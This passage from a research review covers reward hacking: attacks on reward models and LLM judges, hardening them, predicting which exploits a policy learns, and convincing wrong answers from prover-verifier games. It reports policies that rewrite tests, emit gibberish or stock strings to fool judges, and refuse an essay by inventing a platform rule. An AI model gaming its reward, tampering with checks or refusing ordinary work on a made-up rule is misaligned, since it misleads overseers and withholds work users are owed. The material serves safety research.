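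Their own method, Adv-RM, uses a second reward model in place of the missing gold score. Let R₁ be the target's score for an answer and R₂ the second model's score, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let T be the average R₁ of ordinary answers to the same prompt. The attacker's reward is

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T,

R₁ − C otherwise.

The constant C ensures that the second case always gets a lower reward than the first, so the attacker must first write an answer that the target scores above an ordinary one. After that, it gains most by lowering the second model's score, because λ is large (the experiments used 8, 10 and 12). With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 with the target and −3 with the second model gets a reward of 31, while a good answer that scores 3 and 2 gets −17. The attack needed both the threshold and the large λ to succeed often. In a test with a simulated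 gold score, the success rate was 92.9% with the full method, 16.4% when the two models had equal weight, and zero without the threshold.

The method assumes that an answer is bad if the two models disagree about it. To check this, Bukharin and colleagues trained two reward models on the same gold model's labels with different random seeds. Disagreement had almost no correlation with the gold score for ordinary answers (−0.05), but a strong negative one for the attacker's answers (−0.70). Disagreement is therefore a useful sign of low quality only when it is unusually large, and the researchers discarded attacks that produced less disagreement. If both models overrate the same kind of answer, the attacker is not rewarded for finding it.

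Researchers used an 8-billion-parameter model to attack three reward models that ranked highly on a public benchmark, with 27, 70 and 340 billion parameters. Four annotators compared pairs of answers without knowing which method had produced them. An attack counted as successful if the target preferred one answer and the annotators preferred the other. The success rates were 100%, 83% and 79%, from 50 samples for each method. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion model to nonsense in the middle of a long text, and the 340-billion model to text without punctuation. Attacks on one model seldom worked on another.

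### Gibberish and its control

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, avoided the need for the second reward model by making the outputs bad by construction. Their method, TOMPA, relies on the fact that language models handle tokens as numbers. An attacker model writes a response, and a fixed rule replaces each token with another, which usually destroys the meaning. The target reward model scores the scrambled text, and GRPO trains the attacker to raise that score, using no other information from the target. One version of the rule keeps each token's number but looks it up in another model's vocabulary. The other uses a random shuffle of a single vocabulary, fixed before training starts.

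The main target was an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. Zhang and colleagues generated eight responses to each of 100 test prompts and compared each response's score with the score of GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Input | Average score | Share scoring above the GPT-5 answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 answers | 17.48 | – |
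| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack, numbers read in another vocabulary | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack, shuffled vocabulary | 43.78 | 100% |

The random tokens are a control for unfamiliarity. If the target overrated any strange text, they would have scored highly too, but they scored low, so the high scores came from the search. The attacker's responses before training support this, since they averaged −18.15 under the shuffled vocabulary and only 1.1% of them beat GPT-5. The attacks also worked on a second Skywork model built on Qwen, with success rates of 97.9% and 92.9%, compared with 1% for random tokens.

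The control is imperfect because the successful gibberish was very repetitive, while a couple of thousand tokens drawn uniformly from a large vocabulary rarely repeat. The target may overrate repetitive gibberish in general. The untrained attacker's output is a closer match, since shuffled text still repeats its common words, but equally repetitive, unoptimised strings would be a better control.

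A further test suggests that at least one of the exploits is quite narrow. Zhang and colleagues truncated the responses from the first version of the attack to various lengths. The average score stayed below that of the GPT-5 answers up to 1,792 tokens, then jumped from about 7 to more than 30 at the full 2,048. Because 2,048 tokens was the maximum length in training, the attacker may have learned a pattern that works only in a complete response.

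### Reward models that score reasoning steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished answer. This gives a policy more detailed feedback but also gives an attacker more scores to raise. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested such models from two series. The Skywork models estimate the chance of eventual success after each step, and the last estimate becomes the reward. The Qwen model checks each step for errors, and the lowest step score becomes the reward.

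In the first of three tests, which involved no search, GPT-4o rewrote existing solutions, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes adding a mistake. Rewording changed the scores of most solutions by less than 0.1. Adding an invented assumption lowered the Qwen model's scores by 0.78 on average, but the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's by only 0.15. The results for solutions paired with the wrong question are unclear. According to the text, the Skywork model penalised them heavily and the Qwen model hardly at all, but the table of averages gives drops of 0.20 for Skywork and 0.32 for Qwen.

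In the second test, the attacker could read the model's weights and calculate which added tokens would raise the score fastest. Tiwari and colleagues optimised up to 100 tokens on eight flawed solutions to AIME problems, then tried them on eight flawed solutions to the following year's problems. The average score on the new solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924 with the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model, and from 0.320 to 0.389 at best with the 7-billion-parameter version. The Qwen model's score barely rose with one added token and fell with 50 or 100. The attack was strong against only the smallest of the three models, although the paper describes leading process reward models as systematically exploitable.

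The third test used ordinary training, with no instruction to attack. A policy with 1.5 billion parameters learned from each reward model's scores on AIME problems. With the small Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stop.

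The model that best resisted the gradient attack failed fastest in training. The way it computes the reward probably explains both results. The gradient attack could only add tokens to a flawed solution, and the flawed step still set the lowest score. A policy in training can leave out the solution and write only an opening sentence, which contains no error to penalise.

Tiwari and colleagues tested what the policy trained with the Skywork model had learned by rewording its solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward fell from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 for the untrained policy. They attribute this drop, which is 43% of the gain from training, to style. The rest of the gain can't reflect much correct reasoning either, because accuracy was so low. The problems were also extremely hard for such a small policy, which made it more likely to learn exploits.

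### Whether hardening holds

Hardening means changing a reward so that known exploits no longer earn a high score. The groups that tried it stopped most of the exploits they had trained against, but there is less evidence about how well it works against new ones.

Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 machine-written solutions, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as wrong and added them to 160,000 existing training examples. None of the ten test inputs was among the added examples. The two resulting judges, called Master-RM, accepted the test inputs 0.1% and 0.8% of the time on average, and the smaller one agreed with human graders as well as GPT-4o did. Li and colleagues later attacked a Master-RM judge with strings found by attacking other models. The strings fooled it on 2% to 10% of questions, depending on the question set, when submitted as the whole response, and on none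 when added to a wrong solution. Master-RM is a real improvement, although a search aimed at Master-RM itself might find more strings that fool it.

Li and colleagues hardened judges by training them on strings the team had discovered. They first trained Omni-Judge, which belongs to the Llama family, on strings found with Llama models. Its false-positive rate on those strings fell from 99.1% to zero, but its rate on strings found with other families rose slightly, from 30.4% to 32.3%. Sorting the training strings into nine kinds and weighting each kind equally reduced the rate for other families to 10.0%. The variety of strings mattered more than the number. Training on ten strings that covered all nine kinds left a false-positive rate of 4.0%, while training on fifty strings, most of them from two kinds, left a rate of 99.9%. Each of these figures comes from one training run, so the exact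 values may not be stable.

They also repeated the search on the hardened judges, and none of the 50 candidates for Omni-Judge or the 807 for Qwen3-30B worked. The Omni-Judge result means little, because the same search had found only 35 real exploits before hardening, each effective on a single question. The Qwen3-30B result is more impressive, because almost everything had fooled that judge before hardening. In a harder test, 3,954 new strings found with two other models fooled the hardened Omni-Judge on 12.3% of questions.

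Bukharin and colleagues paired about 1,000 of their attacks with ordinary answers, marked the ordinary answer as better, and retrained the reward model from scratch, with no new human labels. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and policies trained on the hardened model kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In the simulated setting, the best quality they reached rose only a little. Adding more than about 1,000 attacks made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Rerunning the same attack can't reveal errors that both reward models share, so its failure is weak evidence that no exploits remain.

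Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, give evidence that errors shared between reward models matter. In their tests, when a user disagreed with a correct answer, a Llama model abandoned it 34.1% of the time before reinforcement learning and 67.6% of the time after it. With a reward model hardened by Adv-RM, the rate was still 47.6%. They attribute this to both reward models having learned from training data with the same bias towards agreement, so the two did not disagree about flattery.

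Their alternative leaves the reward model frozen and trains a detector alongside the attacker. The detector uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability A that a response is genuine. The attacker's reward is the reward model's score plus a multiple of log A, which penalises the attacker more as A falls. A KL penalty keeps the attacker's text fluent. The detector's training examples of exploits come from the attacker's outputs, mainly those that score higher than the answer people preferred and differ from the rejected answer in a different direction than the preferred answer does. Earlier attacks stay in the training mix so that the detector can still detect them.

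Beigi and colleagues then freeze the detector and train a new policy on the reward

R · A^γ,

where R is the reward model's score and γ sets how severe the correction is. With γ = 2, a response that the detector considers 89% likely to be genuine keeps 79% of its score, and one at 21% keeps about 4%. Those two probabilities are the detector's averages for 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits that the reward model had scored almost equally. With this correction, the Llama model gave up correct answers 36.4% of the time, close to its starting rate. On programming tasks, GPT-4 classified 18.4% of its solutions as gaming the tests, compared with 56.9% after ordinary training and 36.4% with Adv-RM.

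The paper reports detector error rates of 4% to 9%, but also an average AUC (the chance that the detector ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit) of 0.82. Those error rates would imply an AUC of at least 0.85 on the same responses, so the figures presumably come from different test sets. Beigi and colleagues keep the detector frozen because they expect ordinary training to put less pressure on it than an attacker trained to evade it would. Their results are consistent with that, but a new attacker trained against the frozen detector would be a harder test. The method also needs the reward model's activations, which outside users of a commercial model can't access.

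Hardening a reward model usually requires a way to tell whether an attack's output is really bad, and in mathematics this can be checked. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets up a game in which a generator alters correct reasoning steps to produce wrong ones that the reward model will accept. The payoffs depend on both the reward model's verdict and whether the altered step is actually valid, so an error can't go undetected just because two models make the same mistake, as can happen in Adv-RM.

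### Why the success rates can't be ranked

The studies differ in what the attacker could see, what it could write and what counted as success.

| Study | What the attack uses | Typical input | Criterion of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | The judge's verdicts | A blank, a punctuation mark or a stock opening | The judge accepts it |
| Li and colleagues | The judge's token probabilities | A short, likely string | Any string in the pool turns a rejection into an acceptance |
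| Bukharin and colleagues | Scores from the target and a second reward model | Mostly readable text with odd defects | The target prefers the attack, and people or a judge prefer the other answer |
| Zhang and colleagues | The target's scores | Up to 2,048 tokens of gibberish | It scores above GPT-5's answer |
| Tiwari and colleagues, gradient test | The target's weights | A flawed solution with added tokens | A higher average score, with no fixed threshold |
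| Beigi and colleagues | The target's scores and a detector's estimates | Fluent flattery, padding or gamed code | Depends on the task |

Changing only the criterion for a successful attack can greatly change the measured success rate. When Bukharin and colleagues attacked a 70-billion-parameter reward model, the success rate was 83% with people as judges, 71% with DeepSeek-R1 and 24% with Llama 405B. The researchers suspect that the attacks fooled the judging models as well. With Llama 405B as the only judge, the reward model would have seemed fairly robust.

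More access to the target didn't always produce a stronger attack. Tiwari and colleagues could read the weights but had little success against two of their three targets, while Zhang and colleagues saw only scores and succeeded almost every time. The comparison is loose because the targets were different and Tiwari and colleagues' attack had to keep the flawed solution in place. Being free to rewrite the whole output may help an attacker more than knowing the target's weights.

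How realistic an input is depends on who might produce it. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, covers attacks such as JudgeDeceiver, which optimises text that manipulates a judge through its prompt, and another that has a model insert emojis into its own response. These are realistic if someone submits text to a judge and wants a good grade. For training, the inputs that matter are those a policy could reach by small changes to what it already writes, such as a blank response or a stock opening. TOMPA's gibberish is not easy to reach this way, because the attacker found it through scrambled tokens and with no KL penalty to keep it near normal text. The TOMPA result is good evidence that a top-ranked reward model is unsafe to maximise without limits, but it doesn't show what ordinary training would produce.

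### What a frozen target leaves out

An attack on a frozen reward shows that an exploit exists, but not that ordinary training would find it. Some of these studies used separate training runs to test whether it would. Li and colleagues trained a small policy on MATH problems ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge and ten times with the hardened one. Five of the runs with the original judge produced at least 200 false positives among their 8,000 outputs, and none of the runs with the hardened judge did.

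A reward model or judge that resists an attack can still fail when used in training. General-Verifier was among the hardest judges to fool with the transferred strings, which worked on less than 4% of questions in every set. When Li and colleagues used it as the reward, all five training runs collapsed. The policy wrote unfinished solutions without an answer, and the verifier made up an answer while grading them and then accepted it. The Qwen process reward model also strongly resisted the gradient attack but failed completely in training. In both cases the policy found a kind of output that the earlier attack had not tried.

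These experiments also lack an outcome-grounded arm, in which the same attacker would search for exploits in a program check with the same budget. All the targets were reward models or language-model judges. Beigi and colleagues ran programs against held-out tests, but only to measure the results; a learned reward model supplied the reward. An exact-match check would reject all ten of the inputs that Zhao and colleagues tried, since none contains an answer. But that comparison would be unfair, because the inputs came from a policy that had learned to fool a language model. An attacker searching a program check would look for parser errors. A checker that rejects empty responses can also still be inaccurate. On a benchmark of ordinary grading that Zhao and colleagues used, the rule-based checker Math-Verify was right 67.0% of the time and GPT-4o 94.2%.

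## Whether known flaws predict what a policy will exploit in training

A list of inputs that fool a judge helps predict a training run only if the policy is likely to write those inputs. One reason to doubt that such lists are predictive is that General-Verifier resisted nearly all of the strings in Li and colleagues' test and still collapsed in every training run. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested this directly in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. They measured the flaws of seven judges, predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first, and then trained the policy.

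Their prediction depends on how often training can reward an exploit. The policy has to write the pattern, and the judge has to accept it. If p is the share of responses that show the pattern (the policy's propensity) and f is the judge's false-positive rate for it, a training step with 256 responses contains on average

256 · p · f

rewarded exploits of that kind. Lyu and colleagues call this number the pattern's exposure. An attack on a frozen judge measures only f.

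Including p, the share of responses that contain a pattern, can reverse the ranking of two flaws. If a policy writes a pattern in 2% of its responses and the judge accepts it 61% of the time, the pattern earns about 3.1 rewards per step. If another pattern appears in 1% of responses and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it earns about 2.3. A red team would list the second pattern as the worse flaw, but training should reinforce the first one sooner.

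### Planting exploits at known rates

Lyu and colleagues trained a policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judges were model-based verifiers, which compared the policy's answers with reference answers. The study used 14 families of exploit, 13 from Huang and colleagues' earlier work on verifiers and one from Zhao and colleagues' stock openings. The families include lone symbols, gibberish, fake system messages and bare assertions that the answer is correct. For each family, the researchers submitted one typical string as the answer to 471 problems and recorded how often each judge accepted it.

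The policy almost never wrote exploits by itself. Only 19 of its 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 families. To raise the propensities, the researchers fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with some replaced by exploits. Each family made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. The researchers rotated these doses across three starting policies so that every family had each dose once, and a family's dose therefore didn't depend on how easily it fooled the judges. They then sampled each starting policy to measure the propensities, and recorded the exposures before training began.

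Of the 36 main runs, 33 used planted policies and three were controls without any exploits in the fine-tuning data. Each run lasted 300 GRPO steps, with eight responses to each of 32 problems per step and the judge's verdict as the only reward. A hidden answer-matching program supplied the gold score. Each evaluation measured the share of outputs that showed a given pattern and were wrong, but that the judge accepted. The pattern counted as exploited if this share rose by at least five percentage points for two evaluations in a row.

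### Which exploit came first

Exploitation set in during 12 of the 33 planted runs, and in all 12 the first pattern to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and the highest propensity in two. Five of the 12 runs used judges that the researchers had held back to test whether the method transferred.

The false-positive rate still helped predict which patterns the policy would exploit. No planted pattern took hold with xVerify, which accepted each string on at most 0.4% of problems. In the 24 runs with the other four judges, an exploited pattern had a 93.7% chance of ranking above an unexploited one by false-positive rate, compared with 97.4% by exposure. A red team can therefore rule out most candidates, but its findings are less reliable for choosing among the rest.

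A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether policies would exploit it. R1-Distill-Verifier was more accurate than the model it was fine-tuned from (0.979 against 0.933), but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original model in only one. Fine-tuning improved its grading but also made it accept a lone symbol on 63% of problems, up from 13%.

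Six further runs separated the two factors more cleanly. Each starting policy had only two planted patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. The researchers chose each pair so that ranking the two patterns by exposure would give a different order from ranking them either by false-positive rate or by propensity. The table shows one of the two runs for each pair.

| Pair | Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Exploited first |
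|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appeal to authority | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Yes |
| 1 | Bare assertion of correctness | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | No |
| 2 | Lone symbol | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Yes |
| 2 | Stock opening | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | No |
| 3 | Bare assertion of correctness | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Yes |
| 3 | Fake system message | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | No |

Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in all six runs. In the first pair, the flaws were planted at rates of 2% and 1%, as in the example above, but the policy wrote the bare assertion less often than its planted rate, which widened the gap. Measuring exposure therefore requires sampling the policy, because the training data alone gives only a rough idea of how the policy behaves.

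Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the first exploit took hold after roughly 280 steps divided by its exposure, so a pattern with an exposure of 3 needed about 90 steps. When the first exploit took hold, the policy had collected between 234 and 804 rewards for it. In the six two-pattern runs, exploitation began somewhat earlier than this rule predicts, but always within the range the researchers had recorded in advance.

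Patching the judge did little to prevent exploitation. In four repeat runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. In two of them, the rule blocked the pattern that had originally taken hold, and another took hold only 10 or 20 steps later than the first had. In the other two, it blocked the pattern with the highest false-positive rate, and the original pattern took hold again. A developer who fixes the flaw that a red team rates as worst may therefore not change what the policy exploits early in training.

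The false-positive rate matters more later in training. In three of the four runs with the first two pairs in the table, the pattern that initially lost had replaced the winner by step 300. Once most outputs in a GRPO group use one exploit, another can gain only if the judge accepts it more often, and in all three runs the replacement had the higher false-positive rate. In the fourth run, the pattern that initially lost disappeared from the policy's outputs before it could take over.

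### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

The researchers classed problems as hard if the original policy solved them once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it solved them five to seven times. Exploitation began in 12 of the 21 planted runs on hard problems and in none of the 12 on easy ones. It once began on hard problems at an exposure of 1.92, but never on easy problems, where some patterns had exposures of up to 9.4.

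The reason is that GRPO gives rare successes a larger advantage. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of responses to hard problems and 61% to 67% of responses to easy ones. An accepted response therefore had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The judges accepted the exploits equally often on both, but each success on a hard problem moved the policy about 2.6 times as far. The advantage on hard problems would still be more than twice as large without the division by the standard deviation, which Dr. GRPO omits.

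An exploit also has to earn more reward than the policy's ordinary answers. A pattern that a judge accepts 61% of the time earns far more than the average response to a hard problem but no more than the average response to an easy one, so training doesn't reinforce it on easy problems. The same effect explains the one patched run in which exposure predicted the wrong pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern only 30% of the time, barely more often than the 26% for ordinary responses, and the pattern never spread. When Lyu and colleagues adjusted exposure for this effect, the chance of ranking an exploited pattern above an unexploited one rose from 97.4% to 99.3%.

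Difficulty may not explain the whole difference, because the hard and easy problems came from different mixtures of sources. However, the gap in advantages was the same size within a single source.

### Where a policy's habits come from

None of the three control runs led to exploitation within 300 steps, even though they used the most vulnerable judge, which accepted bare assertions of correctness on 90% of problems. A red team would have been right to report this as a severe flaw, but the policy didn't find it at this scale. At the policy's natural propensities, its exposure was below 0.03 even if the judge accepted every exploit. Extrapolating the timing rule far beyond its supporting data would put the first exploit after about 10,000 steps.

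The planted runs therefore show which exploit comes to dominate once a policy already writes several, but not how a policy starts writing them. In the main runs, exploits replaced about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples, far more than an ordinary dataset would contain. The 12 runs with exploitation also started from only three policies, all with 1.5 billion parameters, and the detectors could recognise only the 14 known families. A larger policy might find other exploits.

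Small doses of cheating examples do get into training data by accident. In Khalifa, Khan and colleagues' *Countdown-Code* (2026), a model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle inside a small program, and it can edit both the puzzle and the tests. The researchers collected solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, and kept those that passed the tests, as developers commonly do. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept were cheats. Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning without these solutions, two learned to cheat. After fine-tuning on the solutions, several of the others did too, and Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems by the end of training. Llama 3.1 8B still did not learn to cheat.

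The models exploited the same reward in different ways. Qwen2.5-7B, which had seen o4-mini's cheats, nearly always rewrote the tests. Qwen2.5-3B, which had not, changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach. The models also differ in size, which confounds the comparison, but the result is consistent with the idea that a policy exploits whatever it already tends to try. It also extends that idea to tampering with a reward that comes from a program check instead of a judge.

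Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted the flaw in the judge instead. They added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as self-praise or particular words. The bonus was the same in all eight settings, but the policy began to exploit it at step 68 in the earliest case and step 478 in the latest, and in two settings it never did. Exploitation began sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good responses, presumably because training for quality reinforced both. The researchers suspect that the feature was too rare in the two settings without exploitation. Only six runs support the pattern, but they show that the size of a judge's error may be a poor guide to when a policy will start exploiting it.

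### Exploits that nobody would put on a list

A policy can also exploit a judge quickly when no flaw has been planted. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic, using judges that saw the problem and the solution but no reference answer. In 12 combinations of policy and judge, accuracy on new problems never rose by more than 0.04 on average, while the judges accepted more and more wrong solutions. Late in training, the judge Qwen2.5-7B accepted about half of the wrong solutions, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%. When the reward came from checking the answer instead, the larger policy's accuracy rose by 0.054, but the smaller policy had no clear gain from either kind of reward.

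The wrong solutions that the judge accepted were mostly fluent attempts with a mistake in the set-up or the arithmetic. In one, every step was correct except the final sum. A red team that looks for strange strings would not report this as an exploit, but the policy triggered it often. When the smaller policy began training with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge, about three-quarters of its answers were wrong and the judge accepted about a quarter of those, or roughly 13 of the 64 responses in each step.

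This may explain why ordinary accuracy is useful in one study but not in the other. Wang found that judges better at separating right from wrong solutions before training were exploited less severely by the end (a rank correlation of −0.69). The exploits in Wang's study were ordinary wrong answers, which an accuracy test samples directly. Those in Lyu and colleagues' study were so rare that an accuracy test would include hardly any of them.

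Wang also looked for a better predictor by screening eight statistics on the first eight combinations. The best had a rank correlation of 0.95 with how deeply the judge was fooled. In a blind test on three new judges, it ordered two of the three pairs correctly, while the simpler accuracy measure got all three right. A random ordering of the judges would get all three pairs right one time in six, so the test was too small to show which predictor was better.

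Training may mostly multiply errors that are visible from the start. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on medical and science questions, with a judge that marked each criterion on a rubric. They compared its marks with those of three stronger models. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%, but the kinds of error barely changed. Throughout training, the judge gave credit for half of a two-part requirement, for claims that the response only implied, or for being on the right topic. A stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, made about a seventh as many errors, in nearly the same proportions. For this kind of judge, a sample of early mistakes would have predicted later ones well.

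### Judges that write out their reasoning

If training exploits a judge's ordinary errors, a judge that reasons before it scores might be safer. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using general requests whose responses can't be checked against a correct answer. Following the design of Gao and colleagues, they used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge to score responses from 0 to 9. They trained smaller Qwen3 models to imitate its scores, then used the smaller models' scores as the reward for training policies with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

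Non-reasoning judges learned to give the score immediately. Reasoning judges first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning and score, then improved through reinforcement learning. With non-reasoning judges, the policies reached nearly the maximum training reward, but their gold scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, at any of the four strengths tried. With reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, the gold score kept rising, slowly at first and then quickly after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

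When the researchers read the outputs of a Llama 3.1 8B policy trained with a reasoning judge, they found it had stopped doing what users asked. When asked for a 350-word essay about habits, it refused and claimed that the platform's rules forbade such writing. It then marked the response as finished, praised the refusal as correct and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The gold judge accepted the invented rule and gave the refusal a 9. The same strategy appeared consistently in more than 100 outputs.

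The gold judge's instructions already told it to check for attempts to manipulate the score. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still missed it. The strategy also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares a model's responses with those of a baseline. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 and behind only o3 among the models compared, and 39.1% on harder technical requests. A policy trained with a judge that compared pairs of responses also produced manipulative outputs, and it scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on the technical requests.

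How well a judge agreed with the gold judge beforehand did not predict which of these results would follow:

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with the gold judge | Result of training policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | High reward, poor gold score |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 0.897 | High reward, poor gold score |
| 4B, reasoning learned without the gold judge's examples | 0.851 | High reward, poor gold score |
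| 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | High reward, high gold score |
| 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | High reward, high gold score |

The two 4-billion-parameter judges agreed with the gold judge almost equally well, but only the one that had copied the gold judge's reasoning led to high gold scores. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence for the value of detailed supervision. A less favourable explanation is that the smaller judge copied the gold judge's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so outputs that fooled one also fooled the other. That can't be the whole explanation, because the outputs also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. Policies that started from the two Qwen models did less well on the benchmark, so the size of the effect also depends on the policy.

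### A gold score that can be fooled

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score fell while the proxy score rose, which made the problem visible. In the runs with reasoning judges, both scores rose, so anyone looking only at the graphs would have thought training had succeeded, although the policy was refusing to do its task. This can happen when the gold score is itself a judgment, because it can fail in the same way as the proxy.

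Using a judge from another company, or several judges, helps less than one might expect. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B to prefer its own answers that it had judged correct without a reference answer. The share of answers the model accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right, according to a hidden answer check, stayed at about 20%. The model had to answer without written reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. When it could write out its reasoning, the gap between judged and true accuracy was only around 10 points.

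Zhou then showed the answers to judges that were not used in training. A Llama judge accepted 48% of the wrong answers before training and 57% afterwards. For a Gemma judge, the rate rose from 76% to 92%. Even when judges from three model families all had to agree, the rate rose from 44% to 55%. These rates imply that such a panel would have passed about 50% of all answers before training and 57% afterwards, so using it as a gold score would have shown a modest improvement where there was none.

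The most effective repair made the judge solve the problem and commit to an answer before comparing it with the policy's. This reduced its acceptance of wrong answers from 71.9% to 1.2%. Because the judge relies on its own answer, the method works only for problems that it can solve and that have a definite answer.

For open-ended responses, it may be unclear what the gold judge should assess. Mahmoud and colleagues describe their three reference models as a stronger standard than the training judge, but not as the truth. Judges given the rubric preferred the policy after training, but judges without it preferred the model before training. The trained responses covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. The rubric mainly rewarded the presence of content, so applying it more carefully could not correct for what it left out.

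Lyu and colleagues could avoid these difficulties because their problems had whole-number answers that a program could check. Liu and colleagues had no such check and discovered the failure by reading. Readers can easily spot a refusal to write a simple essay, but they would have much more trouble spotting one wrong step in a fluent solution.

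## Optimising wrong answers to convince people and trained checkers

Several groups have trained or selected language models to be convincing, then measured how often people and trained checkers accept their wrong answers. All of them used questions with known answers, which supply the gold score. Researchers can therefore measure how much an attack misleads a judge without relying on anyone's opinion. In some designs the known answers are also part of the reward.

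### A game between provers and a verifier

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, worked with school arithmetic problems at OpenAI. One model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores them without seeing the correct answer. A prompt tells the prover either to be helpful and solve the problem or to be "sneaky" and write a solution with a subtle flaw. Training proceeds in rounds:

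1. The researchers train a verifier on solutions from the original prover and from the provers of earlier rounds, half of them right and half wrong. It learns to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. They train a prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems, assigning it the helpful or sneaky role at random.
3. They add the new prover's solutions to the verifier's training data and start the next round. Both models go back to their original weights, so only the verifier's data changes.

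Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution, minus the average score of the prover's other attempts at that problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

V′ if V′ > 0 and the solution fits the role,

−V′ if V′ > 0 and it does not,

−1 if V′ ≤ 0.

A solution fits the sneaky role if its answer is wrong. The sneaky prover therefore gets a reward of 0.8 for a wrong solution that scores 0.8 above average, −0.8 for an equally convincing right one, and −1 for any unconvincing solution, right or wrong.

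This rule prioritises being convincing over fitting the role. When Kirchner and colleagues reversed these priorities, the two roles developed different styles. A verifier can then do well in training by recognising which role wrote a solution, without learning to check it.

The flaws became subtler over the rounds. Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes. A later one calculates how many gallons of paint are needed for 1,150 square feet if each gallon covers 400. It gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875 and so rounds up to four gallons instead of three, but the rest of the solution is correct.

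To test the verifiers, the researchers trained new attackers that only played the sneaky role or only maximised the verifier's score. These attackers needed more training steps to succeed against verifiers from later rounds. A verifier pretrained with a hundredth of the prover's compute withstood all three kinds of attack for 8,000 steps from the second round onwards. One pretrained with a thousandth remained exploitable by two of the three until the fifth round. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust, possibly because a similar model can more easily predict its mistakes, although the researchers couldn't rule out poor tuning.

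They also gave 75 contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution, and collected almost 16,000 judgments. As a baseline, they had trained another prover only on whether its final answer was right. It became the most accurate prover, but it began solving each problem in several ways, and its solutions grew long and eventually became largely unintelligible. Contractors judged them more slowly and less accurately than the original model's solutions. They got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions over the rounds of the game, and by the end judged them as accurately as the original model's.

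The helpful prover solved more problems than the original model but fewer than the model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax, and they think it may be avoidable if one model finds the answer and a second writes the explanation.

The evidence that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch is weaker. It comes from a pilot with ten contractors, who had a minute per solution and saw the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy fell from round to round, but either fatigue or subtler flaws could have caused the decline.

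### People who check a trained model's work

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) would make a model's wrong answers more convincing even when nobody told it to deceive. RLHF trains a policy against a stand-in for human approval.

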